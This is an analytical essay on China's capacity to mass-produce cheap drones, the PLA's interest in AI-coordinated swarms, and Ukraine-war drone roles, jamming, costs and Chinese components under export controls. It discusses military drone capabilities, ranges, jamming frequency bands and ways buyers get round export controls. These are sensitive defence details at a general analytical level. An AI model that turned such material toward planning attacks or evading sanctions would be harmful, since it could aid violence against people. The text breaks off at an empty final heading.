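# China's capacity to make cheap drones and what it has learned from the drone war in Ukraine

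## The January 2026 report and the jobs drones do in Ukraine

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. Until recently, the best-known ones were large, costly aircraft that armies flew in small numbers. Ukraine entered the war with Russia in February 2022 with drones of this kind, Turkish Bayraktars, and lost nearly all of them within months, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). Small, cheap drones took their place. Ukraine had no real drone industry when Russia invaded. Its president now says it will make 10 million drones in 2026, and Russia will probably make more than 7 million, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). China is not fighting in the war, but Chinese factories supply parts to both sides, and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation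 Army (PLA), have been studying the results.

In January 2026, *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons with Learning from Hawks, Coyotes* (Chin, 2026) connected these subjects in the Wall Street Journal. It described the PLA's effort to have artificial intelligence fly drones in groups. Josh Chin interviewed Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for the article. It went online under that title on 24 January, according to CSET's notice (2026), and ran on the Journal's front page on 26 January under the headline "China Plots AI-Driven Military".

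A blogger who read the print version quoted and paraphrased it at length in *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026). In that summary, the argument runs like this:

- Chinese factories can already make a million or more drones a year.
- Ukraine has shown what drones can do, both as weapons and as decoys that make a defender use up ammunition while the real threat closes in.
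- AI that lets drones work together with little human input would allow the PLA to exploit the lead in hardware that China already has.

Chin also reported a simulation modelled on hunting hawks, a count of Chinese patents on swarms and a truck that launches 48 drones. But he cautioned that military use of the newest AI "is still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy".

The three claims need different evidence. The first is about industry, and it's not obvious whether a million drones a year is a high or low figure. It is a seventh of what Russia expects to make in 2026, which seems low for the country that sells parts to Russia, unless the figure covers only some kinds of drone. It seems high compared with the United States. The Pentagon buys drones by the thousand while Russian and Chinese manufacturers make them by the million, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary by the Russian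 daily Коммерсантъ of an article by that news agency. The second claim depends on what drones do in Ukraine, and the third on whether software can do something that almost nobody there has yet needed it to do.

### Scouts, decoys and attack drones

Most drones in Ukraine scout, strike or act as decoys, and a drone that is good at one of these jobs is usually poor at the others.

Scout drones carry a camera, often a thermal one for night work, and send back live video. The small ones are commercial quadcopters, four-rotor aircraft that can hover, such as the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI. An unmodified Mavic flies about 3 km from its operator. With better antennas and signal boosters, it can fly 15 km out and 15 km back if nobody interferes with the radio link. These figures come from an interviewee in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research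 centre. Oleksandra Molloy interviewed 38 people for the study, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. Larger scouts have wings and stay up longer. Russia's main ones are the Orlan-10, which weighs 18 kg, and the ZALA 421. According to Asia Times, both guide artillery and other drones onto Ukrainian targets.

In one Russian routine, a ZALA circles over an area where Ukraine keeps artillery. When a gun fires and gives away its position, the ZALA's crew passes the location to the crew of a Lancet, a drone that can loiter over an area and then dive into a target. The ZALA stays overhead and films the Lancet's attack, so the Russians know whether to send another Lancet. Molloy calls this a hunter-killer pairing, and both armies use versions of it.

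Cheap attack drones usually can't search for targets themselves, Meduza explains, because they have crude cameras and short flight times. They don't carry better cameras mostly because of cost, so separate scout drones do the searching. Scouts cost more and are easier for air defences to hit. Shooting them down is therefore the best protection against attack drones, and both sides put a lot of effort into it. Even so, drones constantly watch a "kill zone" some 10 to 20 miles wide along the front. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group of soldiers needed four hours to walk one kilometre through it.

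Decoy drones are meant to attract attention or fire. Russia's Gerbera resembles the armed Geran-2 and flies alongside it, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), a paper from Carleton University in Canada. Russia also sends simplified Gerans with no warhead. Defenders must either shoot at a drone that may be harmless or risk letting an armed one through.

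On the night of 5 December 2026 Russia sent 127 drones at Ukraine, including 54 jet-powered Shaheds, which are the armed type, as well as Gerberas and an imitator called Parodiya ("parody"). The Ukrainian news site h.ua reported in *Росія атакувала Україну 127 безпілотниками* (2026) that Ukraine had shot down or jammed 117 of them by 7:30 the next morning, and that drones had struck six places. It is hard to judge the defence by this count, because it includes decoys, and a decoy that draws a missile has served its purpose. Decoys that accompany Gerans have to fly much of the same route, which can be hundreds of kilometres long, but they should be cheaper than the armed version because they have no warhead and a simpler airframe.

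Strike drones come in two main sizes. The small one is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing goggles steers through its camera, usually straight into the target. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* prices it at around $400. One at that price destroyed a Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter worth $19 million, as Chiu reported in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (2026). Few FPV drones hit a helicopter, but the price gap is so large that even rare hits justify the expense. FPV drones that trail a control cable typically reached 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and Molloy cites later cases of 40 to 50 km. The record is far beyond what an ordinary crew can expect. The Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian model in the $500 class with AI guidance for the last part of the flight, reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away (Amir, *Price of record-breaking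 Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, 2026).

The bigger strike weapon is the one-way attack drone, which flies a route its crew plots in advance and explodes at the end. Russia's Geran-2, a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, is the best known. It costs about $35,000 and carries its warhead hundreds of kilometres, to power stations and cities far behind the front. Ukraine has its own, and has tested some at ranges of more than 3,000 km. Molloy describes them as low-cost cruise missiles. An air-defence missile can cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a defender who fires one at every Geran will run short of money or missiles before the attacker runs short of drones. Ukraine's cheapest defence so far is the interceptor drone, which attacks other drones in flight and costs $1,000 to $5,000.

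Ukraine has also built sea drones, uncrewed boats that often carry explosives, to use against Russian ships. The military word for all such equipment is "attritable", which means cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

Cheap, small drones carry small warheads, and neither FPV drones nor Gerans do much damage to concrete. According to Meduza, this is why Russia still spends heavily on ballistic missiles and why soldiers in a good basement can often wait out an attack.

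### Jamming

An FPV pilot depends on two radio links, one carrying commands up to the drone and the other carrying video down. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is strong enough at the receiver, it drowns out the real signal, and the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Many long-range drones navigate by satellite. A defender can jam that signal too, or spoof it by sending a false one that leads the drone astray.

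Jamming was the main defence against drones early in the war, and it worked well against commercial quadcopters because they all used standard frequencies. Within months operators had new firmware that let them switch frequencies, and the two sides have kept adapting to each other since. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they were spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so an army needed far more jammers to cover the same stretch of front, and neither side has enough. Many drones now also hop between frequencies in flight.

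Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a hair-thin glass thread that unreels behind them and carries commands and video, so they can't be jammed. They can also fly down a stairwell into a cellar, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. But they have to carry a heavy spool, and the thread catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, they had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Other drones use software to steer themselves over the last stretch. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone flies to it even if the link fails.

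Jammers also have drawbacks for their owners. They disrupt friendly drones along with the enemy's, and their broadcasts make them easy to find. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone ahead to destroy the jamming station before the rest followed. Meduza nonetheless rates jamming as an important part of any defence, because everything that gets a drone past a jammer costs money, and a drone that needs all of it is no longer so cheap. Anyone counting how many cheap drones a country can make should probably consider whether those drones could still fly when jammed.

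### Many drones and a swarm

Journalists and soldiers use "swarm" for any large number of drones. In the stricter sense, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through software, so nobody has to steer each one.

By that definition the war in Ukraine is a war of mass, with very little swarming in it. Every drone there still needs at least one human operator, Meduza wrote in July 2026, and will go on needing one until AI can find targets and decide to attack them unaided. Gerans need no pilot in goggles, but people plot their routes before launch, and a hundred aircraft following a hundred routes are not coordinating in any useful sense. (Meduza itself slips into the looser usage a few paragraphs later, where it writes of guns that struggle to counter "entire drone swarms".)

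Suppose an army sends 50 drones to search a stretch of coast for three missile launchers. Today that takes about 50 pilots, who have to agree over the radio who searches where and who attacks what. With a swarm, one person marks the area on a map and the drones divide it among themselves. When one drone spots a launcher, it passes on the position and the software assigns two or three others to attack. If the defenders shoot one of those down, another takes its place. A swarm would be somewhat faster, but its main advantage is that it needs fewer trained operators. Drone units require a great many of them, in armies that are already short of infantry.

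Swarms currently rely almost entirely on radio links between the drones, which an enemy can jam. This is the main reservation in the blogger's summary of Chin's article. The solutions used for single drones work poorly for swarms. A fibre-optic cable connects a drone to its operator, not to other drones, and a drone that finishes its attack on its own after losing contact is no longer acting as part of the swarm. The article also raised the concern that software rules that produce orderly group behaviour in theory may not work on a realistic battlefield.

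Russia and Ukraine have shown that large numbers of cheap drones, with a human operator for nearly every one, can wear down a defence and pin an army in place. This doesn't show that drones that manage themselves would do it better, or could do it at all under jamming. The blogger's claim that "drone swarms" have already proved themselves as decoys is therefore a lesson about Ukraine only if "swarm" means "a lot of drones".

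### The PLA and Taiwan

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state, and includes the army, navy, air force and missile forces. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its officers have to learn from other countries' wars.

The PLA was interested in swarms before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) describes significant Chinese investment in robotics and swarming as part of the PLA's aim to become a "world-class military". The PLA calls building AI into weapons, command and logistics "intelligentization". Chinese officers studying Ukraine therefore already have a plan, which probably affects which lessons they notice.

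The war they mainly plan for is over Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims and has never ruled out taking by force. An invasion would mean landing troops from the sea, possibly while American ships and aircraft tried to stop them. In Ukraine, by contrast, two armies are dug in along a line that has barely moved in four years. One of Molloy's interviewees warned against applying lessons about drones from one battlefield to another, and gave a Pacific conflict as an example.

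The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A typical FPV drone cannot fly nearly that far, and even the record flight of 110 km would fall short. The PLA would therefore have to carry its FPV drones across by ship or aircraft, except in attacks on the few small islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast. One-way attack drones and their decoys could cross from the mainland, but they cost far more than $400 each.

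## Whether China can make a million cheap drones a year

China already makes more than a million small drones a year. It exported 3.29 million in the first nine months of 2025, most of them probably civilian. Chin's figure, a "million or more" in the blogger's summary, could mean what civilian factories make now, what arms makers make now, or what all of them could make after switching to war production (surge capacity). It is also easy to confuse with the number of drones the PLA has ordered. There is good evidence about civilian output but very little about the PLA's orders, and one estimate puts surge capacity at a billion drones.

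### Civilian output

China's National Bureau of Statistics tracks civilian drone production, but it announced the 2025 result only as a growth rate of 37.3%, according to Seetao's *Drone production surges by 37.3%, leading a new wave in the industry* (2026). The southern province of Guangdong reported growth of 39% and a 90% share of national output, according to 吴 (2026), in *智造对话|低空经济如何赋能广东“制造强省”建设*. Working out how many drones China makes from these percentages requires a unit count, and the best place to look for one is the customs data.

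China exported 3.289 million drones from January to September 2025, 46% more than in the same months of 2024, according to *中国无人驾驶航空器贸易月度监测报告* (2025), a monthly report on the drone trade by 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室, a lab at a Beijing university. They were worth $2.12 billion, or about $640 each. A few expensive farm and cargo drones raise that average, so the typical one was probably cheaper. About 97% of the exported drones could fly only by remote control. The drone vendor Airmobi puts exports at 3.25 million from January to November 2024, so China exported slightly more in nine months of 2025 than in eleven months of 2024.

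Drones sold inside China come on top of this, and two government bodies publish totals that seem comparable but differ. The Civil Aviation Administration of China had 3.287 million drones on its register at the end of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drone flights in China rose nearly 70% in 2025 over 2024* (2026). The similarity to the nine-month export figure is a coincidence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had recorded 5.29 million drones by 30 December, along with 1,081 manufacturers and 3,623 types of product, according to Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-25* (2026).

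The two bodies count drones at different moments. Since 1 January 2024, owners have had to register every civilian drone under their real names with the aviation authority before flying it, according to 赵's *民航局:UOM平台明日上线,所有民用无人机用户须实名登记* (2023). The ministry gets its numbers from manufacturers. Its draft rule, *民用无人驾驶航空器生产管理若干规定（征求意见稿）*, requires every drone except a flying toy to have a unique code that combines the maker, the model and a serial number, which the maker must file before the drone goes on the market. The final rule is in force, since officials in Chongqing planned spot checks of makers' filings under it in March 2026, according to 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *2026年度民用无人驾驶航空器生产企业唯一产品识别码备案情况“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案* (2026). The Chinese news site 环球网 uses the rule's word for filing when it gives the 5.29 million. In another article, it describes the aviation authority's total as real-name registrations,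 up from 517,000 in 2020.

Drones that are still in warehouses, or whose buyers never registered them, therefore count towards the ministry's total but not the aviation authority's. Some owners have probably also taken crashed drones off the register, while the drones' factory codes stay on file. It is unclear how much of the two-million gap each of these explains.

Most exported drones are probably in neither total. The draft rule covered drones for sale or use in China, and the two export figures add up to about 6.5 million drones in twenty months, which is more than the ministry has on file.

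Adding exports to domestic sales therefore gives an estimate of about 5.5 million civilian drones a year. Exports came to about 4.4 million in 2025 if they kept up their nine-month pace. The aviation authority's register grew from about 2.18 million drones to 3.287 million that year, which adds 1.1 million. The estimate is crude because some newly registered drones may have been made years earlier and many new ones are never registered. The true figure could easily be a million higher or lower, but it can't plausibly be as low as one million.

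These numbers predate the latest American restrictions. In December 2025 the US communications regulator barred foreign makers from selling new drone models in the country, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. By August 2026 the United States had also imposed tariffs of up to 100% on drones, according to a later issue of the bulletin (2026). But American buyers took only 7.4% of China's drone exports by value in the first nine months of 2025. Losing all of them would cost Chinese factories much less than they had gained in the previous year, and the factories would still have their machines.

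If Chin's million means all small drones, it is far below what China can make, since China exports that many in under three months. It might instead refer to one class of drone. Farm drones are too few, since DJI, the market leader, had shipped just over 200,000 worldwide in 2025 by mid-November, according to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025). Small attack drones are a better candidate, because a figure of almost a million for these was already circulating. The blogger's summary doesn't make clear which drones Chin's figure covers.

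### Military output

China publishes no comparable count of military drones. Large state-owned groups dominate the military side of the industry, according to Defense One's *China's burgeoning drone arsenal shows power of civil-military fusion* (2025). The best known are AVIC, which makes the Wing Loong series, and CASC, which makes the Caihong series. China's armed forces use both series of large drones, and China exports them to countries including Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. They are more like the Bayraktars that Ukraine lost in 2022 than like FPV drones.

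An AVIC subsidiary that makes drones had revenue of 3.02 billion yuan (about $430 million) in 2025, according to the preliminary results in 中无人机's *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026). That was more than four times its revenue in 2024, a bad year in which it made a loss. We can't infer the number of drones from these accounts, because $430 million would buy about a hundred large armed drones at, say, $4 million each, or about a million FPV drones at $400 each.

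Smaller private companies are more likely to make cheap drones and their parts, and many of them seem to want military work. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) lists several products offered by nominally civilian firms that have little obvious civilian use, including a radio link with a range of 100 km and a coating that absorbs radar. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertised a camera module that recognises targets by itself and fits a 10-inch FPV drone. Hosford thinks the company is probably looking for PLA contracts, though advertisements like this show only what companies would like to sell.

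There is some evidence that such companies win defence contracts. *Civilian Skies, Military Ties* (Burke and Grumbach, 2026) followed firms that first exhibited at Shenzhen's big drone fair in 2024 and returned in 2026. These firms averaged 2.8 defence contracts each in the three years before their first fair and 4.5 in the two years after it. Burke and Grumbach call this a 60% increase, but the second period is a year shorter, so the number of contracts per year more than doubled. The fair may not have caused the increase, since firms that keep paying for a stand are probably growing anyway. It is also unclear how many drones were involved, since one contract might be for ten thousand drones and another for software.

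### The reported order for almost a million

The figure of almost a million attack drones for the PLA comes from one conversation. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* quotes a representative of Poly Technologies, a state-owned company better known for exporting arms, as saying it had "an order for almost a million drones for our government". Delivery was due by 2026, and the representative said the company was turning away other customers to meet the order.

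Defence Blog did not name this person, and it gave no contract, price or model. The speaker doesn't mention attack drones in the quoted words. "Kamikaze" is Defence Blog's description, which may come from another part of the conversation. The speaker also had a reason to exaggerate, because a huge order from the home government is good advertising for an arms company.

The price narrows down what the order could be. A million drones like the Geran-2, at $35,000 each, would cost $35 billion, about a seventh of China's official defence budget for 2025. It is hard to believe China would spend that much on them. A million FPV drones at $400 each would cost $400 million, which the PLA could easily afford. So if the order exists, it is almost certainly for small drones that can't cross the Taiwan Strait by themselves.

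Defense One's account fits poorly with an order this large. In June 2025 the PLA was apparently still working out what kinds of drone it needed, with options including long-endurance drones, swarms and drones that accompany piloted fighters. An army at that stage wouldn't normally buy a million drones of one kind, though FPV drones are cheap enough that the PLA might buy them for training while it decided on the rest.

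A contract notice would be the most direct confirmation. The PLA publishes many of its contract awards, and CSET used 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 for a report on military AI alone. But the PLA would probably keep an order like this secret, so the lack of a notice proves little. Suppliers' accounts may be a better place to look. A million quadcopters need a million batteries and four million motors, and a listed company that sold even a tenth of those might have to disclose it. The drones should also be visible in use. A million is about one for every two people in the PLA, so ordinary infantry units should be training with them constantly, unless most are in storage. With 2026 nearly over, deliveries should be almost complete, so this kind of evidence should already exist if the claim is true.

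### The billion-drone estimate

In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) made a far bigger claim, that China's civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually without slowing the rest of the economy. They calculated that this would take less than 1% of China's assembly capacity and less than 5% of its battery output. Feldmann is a manufacturing entrepreneur and Keselman lectures at MIT. They were arguing that the United States should spend $25–30 billion on small drones, so a high estimate of China's capacity supported their case.

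Their estimate that batteries for a billion drones would take less than 5% of China's output is too low. They put the requirement at 0.25 terawatt-hours, or 250 watt-hours per drone, which is roughly a kilogram of lithium-ion cells and plenty for an FPV drone. For that to be less than 5% of output, China would have to make more than 5 terawatt-hours of batteries a year. The industry ministry put lithium-ion production in 2024 at about 1.17 terawatt-hours, and at that level the drones would take 21%. China could perhaps divert a fifth of its batteries in a war, but that would certainly leave its carmakers with fewer.

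The assembly figure contains a slip in the arithmetic. Feldmann and Keselman only show their working for the American car industry. An FPV drone has about ten parts and a car has about 30,000, and the United States builds about 10 million cars a year. A billion drones would therefore have 10 billion parts, against 300 billion in the cars. That is 3.3%, and they give the answer as approximately 1%. (China builds about three times as many vehicles as the United States, so 1% happens to be about right for China.)

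Parts are probably the wrong thing to count anyway. The list of ten counts the motors as one part, but a quadcopter has four, so a billion quadcopters would need four billion motors. Workers also have to test each drone and match its radio to a controller, which takes time however few parts there are.

A bigger omission is the explosive, since the drones are supposed to be armed. Feldmann and Keselman list only plastics, motors, batteries, circuit boards, cameras and assembly as requirements. At one kilogram of explosive each, a billion drones a year would need a million tonnes of it, as well as a billion fuses. Car and phone factories can't make either. To use up a billion drones in a year, the PLA would have to launch 2.7 million a day.

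The estimate is much more convincing for 10 million drones than for a billion. If each drone had a 250 watt-hour battery and carried a kilogram of explosive, 10 million would require about 0.2% of China's 2024 battery output and 10,000 tonnes of explosive. Chinese factories already produce components on this scale, since they supply many of the parts for the roughly 17 million drones that Russia and Ukraine together expected to make in 2026.

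It is harder to say how quickly China could reach a million drones a year. The best evidence is Ukraine's experience, described in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, an interview with Cat Buchatskiy of the Ukrainian military analysis group Snake Island. Ukraine made about 3,000 drones in all when Russia invaded, and its biggest FPV makers then needed two to three years to reach large-scale production. One Ukrainian factory now makes 10,000 drones a month, so eight or nine factories of that size would make a million a year.

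Ukraine's companies had to start almost from nothing. They funded their growth with state contracts and their own money, and they still bring in parts by truck through Poland because cargo planes can't land in Ukraine. Chinese companies have the parts nearby and a workforce that already builds drones. An FPV drone is also simpler than a camera drone. Chinese companies could probably reach several million attack drones a year much faster than Ukraine did, perhaps within the one year that Feldmann and Keselman allow, but no Chinese factory has shown this publicly.

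China's industry is also very concentrated. Guangdong makes nine-tenths of the country's drones, and DJI, which is based there, has over 70% of global sales of personal drones, according to Burke and Grumbach. This would help the government in a mobilisation, because it could reach most of the industry through one province and one company. But it would also make the industry easier for an enemy to hit with long-range missiles, since Guangdong is on the coast. Ukraine has moved many of its production lines underground to protect them from Russian strikes, which makes expansion slower and more expensive.

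### Compared with Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Ukraine and Russia are the obvious countries to compare with China on making a million drones, and the United States is the country most likely to fight China over Taiwan. The main American effort is a programme to buy more than 300,000 one-way attack drones, which the Pentagon announced in December 2025. The price should fall from $5,000 to about $2,300 per drone over the programme's four phases, according to Small Wars Journal's *War Department Asks Industry to Make More Than 300K Drones, Quickly, Cheaply* (2025).

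The available figures don't all measure the same thing:

| Country | Drones | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Up to 5 million a year | FPV drones that its factories could make |
| Ukraine | 10 million in 2026 | All drones, according to its president |
| Russia | More than 7 million in 2026 | All drones, as an outside estimate |
| United States | More than 300,000 in total | Planned purchases of one-way attack drones over four phases |
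| China | About 5.5 million in 2025 | Civilian drones, estimated from exports and registrations |

On these numbers, a million attack drones a year would put China well behind both Russia and Ukraine. This is unsurprising, since China isn't fighting a war that uses up its drones. Its civilian drone output is in the same range as either country's military output, and it reached that level without mobilising.

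The United States is far behind all three. Its entire 300,000-drone programme equals about 11 days of Ukraine's planned production for 2026. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was still buying drones by the thousand in 2026, so most of the 300,000 had probably not been delivered. Training was at an early stage too. In May, DroneXL (2026) described a Marine unit that had just spent three weeks learning to fly FPV drones before deploying, when China and Russia could each make millions a year. Feldmann and Keselman are more hopeful about American industry, which they think could have a production line for a million drones a year within 12 months and reach 100 million a year by the fifth year. If they are right, a million a year is only a small first step for a large industrial country, and China's ability to make that many is hardly remarkable.

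A million drones also wouldn't last long in a war like Ukraine's. If Ukraine uses FPV drones as fast as its factories can make them, at 5 million a year, it would use up a million in about ten weeks. If it uses all types at the rate its president has planned, a million would last about five weeks. These figures are rough, because some drones are in storage or in transit and factories don't always run at full capacity.

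Stockpiles also go out of date. Buchatskiy explains that Ukrainian units almost always replace the video transmitter on a new FPV drone, because the manufacturer can't predict which frequencies will be usable when the drone reaches the front. Many units have workshops where soldiers take new drones apart and rebuild them for the next mission. If the PLA did take delivery of almost a million drones by 2026, it might have to refit many of them before they could fly through Taiwanese jamming. A country with working factories and a supply of fresh parts would have less need for a stockpile.

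The ten-week figure probably doesn't apply to Taiwan. In the first days of a landing, the PLA would have few crews ashore to fly FPV drones, so it would rely more on one-way attack drones launched from the mainland. Neither Chin's figure of a million nor the Poly Technologies order shows how many of these attack drones China has.

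## Chinese parts in Russian and Ukrainian drones

China's role in the war is easier to document through parts than through finished drones. Of the 30 Ukrainian manufacturers surveyed for Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* (October 2025), 29 imported components from China. Kullab's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026) reports that Russia depends on China even more, partly because Western sanctions cut it off from other suppliers. Both countries assemble their own drones, so the origin of the components matters most, and it varies a lot from part to part.

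### The parts of an FPV drone

The frame is the easiest part to replace. More than 85% of the surveyed companies make their own frames and hulls or buy them from other Ukrainian firms, though much of the carbon fibre comes from abroad.

An FPV drone usually has four motors, each containing permanent magnets that push against copper coils when current flows. The best magnets for this contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, because they produce a lot of turning force for their size. China produces about 90% of the world's neodymium, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. One of Tollast's interviewees said drone buyers could insist on non-Chinese magnets, but at ten times the cost.

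Hobbyists can build a motor at home, but Allan Evans, who runs the American company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones cheaply. Ukrainian tax law adds to the difficulty, because finished components enter the country free of VAT and customs duty while magnets for Ukrainian-made motors are subject to VAT. Importing a Chinese motor can therefore be cheaper than building one. Russia has a similar problem. Its companies advertise drones as domestically assembled, but the motors still carry Chinese brand names.

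Ukrainian workshops have assembled their own battery packs since 2023, mostly from Chinese and South Korean cells. This lets them adapt a pack to a particular drone, but Ukraine has no industry that could make the cells. China has already used batteries as leverage against an American drone maker, Skydio, by holding back supplies in late 2024.

A **flight controller** is the circuit board that turns the pilot's commands into instructions for the motors. The Chinese company SpeedyBee dominated the Ukrainian market until local firms began assembling their own. The Ukrainian company Vyriy sells an alternative with a European processor and a Japanese motion sensor, but the chip that overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video is Chinese. Snake Island Institute found no affordable substitute for that chip. A drone could probably fly without it, but the pilot would have to guess the remaining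 charge.

The other chips are often impossible to trace. In an American survey that Tollast cites, 44% of circuit-board companies couldn't tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants. Even a chip with a European brand name may have been made in China, because STMicroelectronics, whose processors are standard in flight controllers, has expanded production there.

**Cameras.** Ordinary video cameras are available from Japan and elsewhere, but they cost more than Chinese models. Thermal cameras are much harder to replace. Ukrainian companies design and assemble them, and some of their models cost no more than Chinese ones, but the lenses and heat sensors are imported. Many of the lenses use germanium, and China controls over 80% of germanium production. Andrii Taganskyi of the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems told Kullab that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a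 year, while Ukraine needs about 4 million.

Half of the surveyed companies buy communication systems from Ukrainian suppliers, which makes radios one of the more successful cases of local sourcing. The amplifiers and filters inside them are still mostly foreign. Ukrainian firms also wind reels of 25–30 km for fibre-optic drones, but they import the glass fibre. A plant to make it would take years to build and cost tens of millions of dollars. Only one Ukrainian company makes the converter between electrical signals and light that the reel also needs.

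Prices explain much of the remaining dependence. These come from DroneXL (2026) for motors, Tollast for controllers and Snake Island Institute for the small electronics:

| Part | Chinese price | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | About $70 | About $150, made in Ukraine |
| Flight controller with speed controller | $70 | Over $180, meeting US rules against Chinese parts |
| Power transistor | $0.20–0.30 | $1–1.50, American or German |
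| Small connector | $0.05–0.10 | Often over $0.50, American or Japanese |

The motor prices are probably for a set of four or for the motors of a larger drone. They can't be for single motors on a $400 FPV drone, since four at $70 each would cost $280.

Magnets are a small part of a drone's total cost, so a tenfold increase in their price would raise the drone's price by much less. Oleksandr Yakovenko of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. A 60% increase would bring the cost of a $400 drone to $640. The fall in production would probably be harder for Ukraine to accept than the extra cost, because a 60% cut would reduce planned output from 10 million drones a year to about 4 million.

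### How far Ukraine has cut its dependence

In early 2024, direct purchases from China made up almost 90% of Ukraine's spending on imported drone parts. The share fell to about 38% in the first half of 2025 and to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. Kullab warns that the real fall is smaller, because many parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China.

The customs figures also seem to leave out much of the trade. They record $135 million in component imports in 2024, when Ukraine made roughly two million drones. That is less than $70 per drone, about the price of one Chinese flight-controller set. Many batteries, motors and chips probably enter under other customs headings because they also have civilian uses. The 28% figure is therefore good evidence that direct purchases have become less important, but it doesn't measure how much of a Ukrainian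 drone is Chinese.

The website Chinascope gives 38% as the share of Chinese components in Ukrainian drones in 2025, but this appears to be China's share of imports. *Drones are Funding Russia's War Against Ukraine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that manufacturers said Chinese components made up as much as 65% of their drones.

Individual companies have reduced their reliance on Chinese parts. Three years ago, Vyriy got nearly 90% of the components in its attack drones from China, and its founder now says 70–80% are made in Ukraine. The change is large even though that figure includes any Ukrainian-made flight controller, even one with a Chinese chip.

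Fire Point, which makes the long-range FP-1, avoids Chinese parts, buys 90% of its components in Ukraine and gets the rest from Europe and allied countries, according to Fulco in *Ukrajina smanjuje zavisnost od kineskih dronova, ali ključni nedostaci i dalje postoje*, an October 2026 Radio Free Europe article. The company makes 200 to 260 drones a day, or at most about 95,000 a year. Long-range drones are also expensive enough that paying more for a motor or chip matters less. Fire Point's success therefore doesn't show that Ukraine could make millions of $400 drones without Chinese parts.

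Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from the European Union to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). This suggests that Ukraine's government doesn't think European suppliers can replace them.

### Export controls and how buyers get round them

China has tightened its controls in several rounds. Snake Island Institute lists the first four, and FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) describes the last:

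- **June 2023:** a ban on exporting long-range drones over 7 kg to Russia or Ukraine.
- **September 2023:** licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, targeting lasers, some radio equipment and anti-drone systems.
- **December 2023:** controls on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
- **September 2024:** restrictions on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
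- **October 2025:** an announcement of sweeping new restrictions on exports involving rare earths.

A licence requirement allows exports with the government's permission, which may come late or not at all. In the year after the 2024 round, China was still the direct source of 38% of Ukraine's component imports, according to Snake Island Institute, and almost all of the 30 companies it surveyed were still buying there. These data contradict the institute's claim that the round effectively cut Ukraine off from the restricted parts. Twelve of the companies reported delays from China, and seven reported trouble with customs or logistics. A year after the rare-earth announcement, manufacturers told Kullab that their magnets still largely came from China.

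Ukrainian buyers usually get round the controls by ordering through a company in Poland, Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, which forwards the parts to Ukraine. Vyriy's founder estimated that this adds only 1–2% to the price and that the delay is a bigger problem. Chinese sellers have raised prices far more than the intermediaries have. Some flight controllers had tripled in price by February 2024, and by mid-2025 suppliers were asking at least double for many items, citing the cost and risk of getting licences.

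Russia uses intermediaries too. In 2023 the United States sanctioned Aeromotus, an Emirati company that resold DJI drones to Russian importers. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese engines for Russian attack drones had been falsely labeled as "cooling units" when they were shipped.

Ukraine can lose supplies of fibre-optic cable even without export controls. None of the first four rounds of controls names optical fibre, which is an ordinary telecommunications product. But Tollast writes that Ukrainian buyers have reported Chinese sellers accepting their offers and then selling the cable to Russians who bid more. Ukraine has no fibre industry of its own, so the price it pays depends on how much Russia is willing to pay.

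Russian companies sometimes buy a supplier's factory or production lines instead of its parts. Yakovenko was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when, by his account, Russian buyers bought the plant. Vyriy's founder described a Russian customer that bought a supplier's production lines to move them to Russia. That sale helped Ukraine, because the supplier no longer had a large Russian order to fill and could deliver to Vyriy almost immediately. Both accounts come from Ukrainian businessmen who were competing for the same motors, and I have seen no Chinese or Russian confirmation.

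### Beijing's position

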